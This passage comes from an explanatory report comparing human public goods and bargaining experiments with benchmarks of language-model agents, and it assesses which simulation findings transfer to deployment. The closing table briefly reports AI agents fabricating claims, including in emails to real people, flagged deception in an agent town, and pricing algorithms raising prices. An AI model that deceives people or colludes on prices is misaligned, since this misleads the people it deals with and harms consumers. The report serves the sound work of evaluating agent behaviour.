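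Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, ran a public goods game with groups of 4 and 10. People contributed more when the return per token was higher. Larger groups contributed less when the return fell as the group grew, but not when it stayed the same.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) then extended the game to groups of 40 and 100. Its 87 experiments involved 1,908 students. Since paying and seating 100 people at once was impractical, most students made one decision every few days from a campus computer and earned extra course credit instead of cash. The economists first repeated the experiments with groups of 4 and 10 under the new procedure. Only one of 40 round-by-round comparisons with the earlier data showed a significant difference.

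The conclusion that higher returns increase contributions did not hold in groups of 40 and 100, where people gave about as much at a return of 0.30 as at 0.75. The results did support the conclusion that size alone doesn't reduce contributions. Group size made no clear difference at a return of 0.75, and at 0.30 the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the small ones.

To explain this, the economists calculated how much others would have to give for a contributor to break even. With N members and a return of r, each of the others must give

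(1 − r) / (r(N − 1))

tokens, on average, for every token the contributor gives.

| Group size | Return of 0.30 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

In a group of four, the lower return makes contributing much riskier. In a group of 100, a contributor needs very little from each of the others to break even at either return. If this explains the result, a much lower return should reduce contributions in large groups too. At a return of 0.03, each of the others in a group of 40 would have to give 0.83 tokens for every token the contributor gives, roughly as many as in a group of four at 0.30. When the economists tested this, contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds. Testing different group sizes at only 0.30 and 0.75 would have wrongly suggested that returns don't matter in large groups.

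The evidence has two weaknesses. There were only three groups of 100 at each return, so the economists could have missed a moderate difference. They also counted students who didn't log in as giving nothing, and missing logins were more common in groups of four at the lower return than at the higher one. That could make the small groups look less generous, though not logging in may itself be a way of free riding. But missing logins can't explain the generosity of the larger groups, because three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session at a return of 0.30 contributed even more than the groups playing for course credit.

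Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) let members of groups of 4 and 40 pay to punish one another. With the return per token held constant, punishment remained effective in the groups of 40 and improved efficiency more than in the groups of 4.

### Agents compared with human data

Punishment had a different effect on language-model agents than on people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used 9,115 runs to compare 12 models with published results from people in five kinds of game. Each model was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Agents counted as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within a margin fixed in advance.

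| Game | Human result | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | People give about 50% of their points | 8 of 11 models matched |
| Public goods, tenth round | About 15% | None of 11 matched |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% cooperation | None of 12 models fell in this range |
| Offers when splitting 100 points | About 40 points | 1 of 12 matched |
| Naming game | A shared convention always forms | One usually formed with 10 of 12 models |
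| Overturning a convention | Takes a committed minority of 21–25% | None of the 7 models with an estimate fell in this range |

The agents resembled people mostly at the start of an interaction, not after repeated play. People usually give less over the rounds of a public goods game, but seven of the eleven models gave more by the end. Adding punishment, which raises contributions among people, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

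Even where agents matched people, they mostly matched the average. Qwen3-14B's average first-round contribution was 50% in every run, so its agents probably all gave half. People vary much more: by the last round in Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100, more than a third gave nothing, while 15–20% gave everything. The closest match to a full human distribution came in a game where players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Qwen3-32B's requests would have to shift by an average of about 0.6 points to reproduce the human distribution, compared with 5.7 points for the worst model.

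#### Why human data can't settle the matter

An experiment can be right about agents even if they behave unlike people, as with the simulated diners who book every table. Bin Tareaf tested a simple program that contributes when others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do and unlike those of most language models. The program is therefore a better stand-in for people than most of these models are, but it would be a worse one for deployed agents that run on them.

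A match between model and human results can also be misleading, because the model may have learned the human result from its training data. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally leaves both with nothing, and people often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing gave the responder 40 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were still applying the usual human threshold, even though refusing would have earned it more. A bargaining assistant that did this would lose its owner money. Only one model, R1-Distill, consistently refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

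Small details of the set-up also changed the results. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. An experimenter could have found that the model behaved like people or that it didn't, depending on which option came first.

The human data are also limited, because most come from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and some of the benchmarks are based on a single experiment.

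### Which kinds of finding are likely to transfer

The chance that a finding will transfer depends heavily on what is being claimed. The confidence levels below are judgements, not calculated probabilities. They apply only if the finding has passed the relevant robustness checks and the deployed agents resemble the tested ones.

| Kind of finding | Conditions for transfer | Evidence | Confidence |
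|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | Deployed agents have the same abilities and a similar reason to act, and no safeguard blocks them | Agents fabricated claims both in Emergence World and in the AI Village's emails to real people | High that it can happen, but this gives no estimate of how often |
| The direction of a controlled contrast | The comparison includes effects on competitors, and the incentives stay similar as the population grows | Algorithms raised prices in simulations, and margins rose at petrol stations where both competitors appeared to adopt. But punishment helped groups of people and harmed some groups of agents | Moderate to high between similar agents, low between people and agents |
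| A mechanism with known exposure | The experimenter knows every important route, can calculate exposure in the target deployment, and has measured the response of the deployed model | Exposure multiplied by response predicted the effect of gossip among programmed agents. Tests with language models covered only two population sizes | Fairly high for exposure, moderate for the total effect |
| A rate | The models, instructions, mix of agents and incentives all match, and the measurement is recent | A persona's format changed cooperation by 75 percentage points. Claude's baseline rate of giving changed within days, although bad reports still reduced it | Low without a new measurement in the target setting |
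| A threshold | The conditions for a rate hold, and tests cover sizes or shares on both sides of the threshold | The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. One predicted collapse came at a population 2 to 2.5 times larger than forecast | Moderate that a threshold exists, low for its exact position |
| A ranking of models | The task, group size and model versions match, and the gaps between models are large | Gemini did well in groups of four in the common pool game but worse than Claude and GPT in groups of 64 | Low outside the tested task and group size |
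| An absence of failure | There are enough independent runs, they last long enough, and agents have the same tools and opportunities as in deployment | The all-Claude town had no flagged deception for nine days, then 29 flagged actions. Thirty runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 10% | Very low from a few short runs, higher for a specific failure after hundreds of realistic ones |
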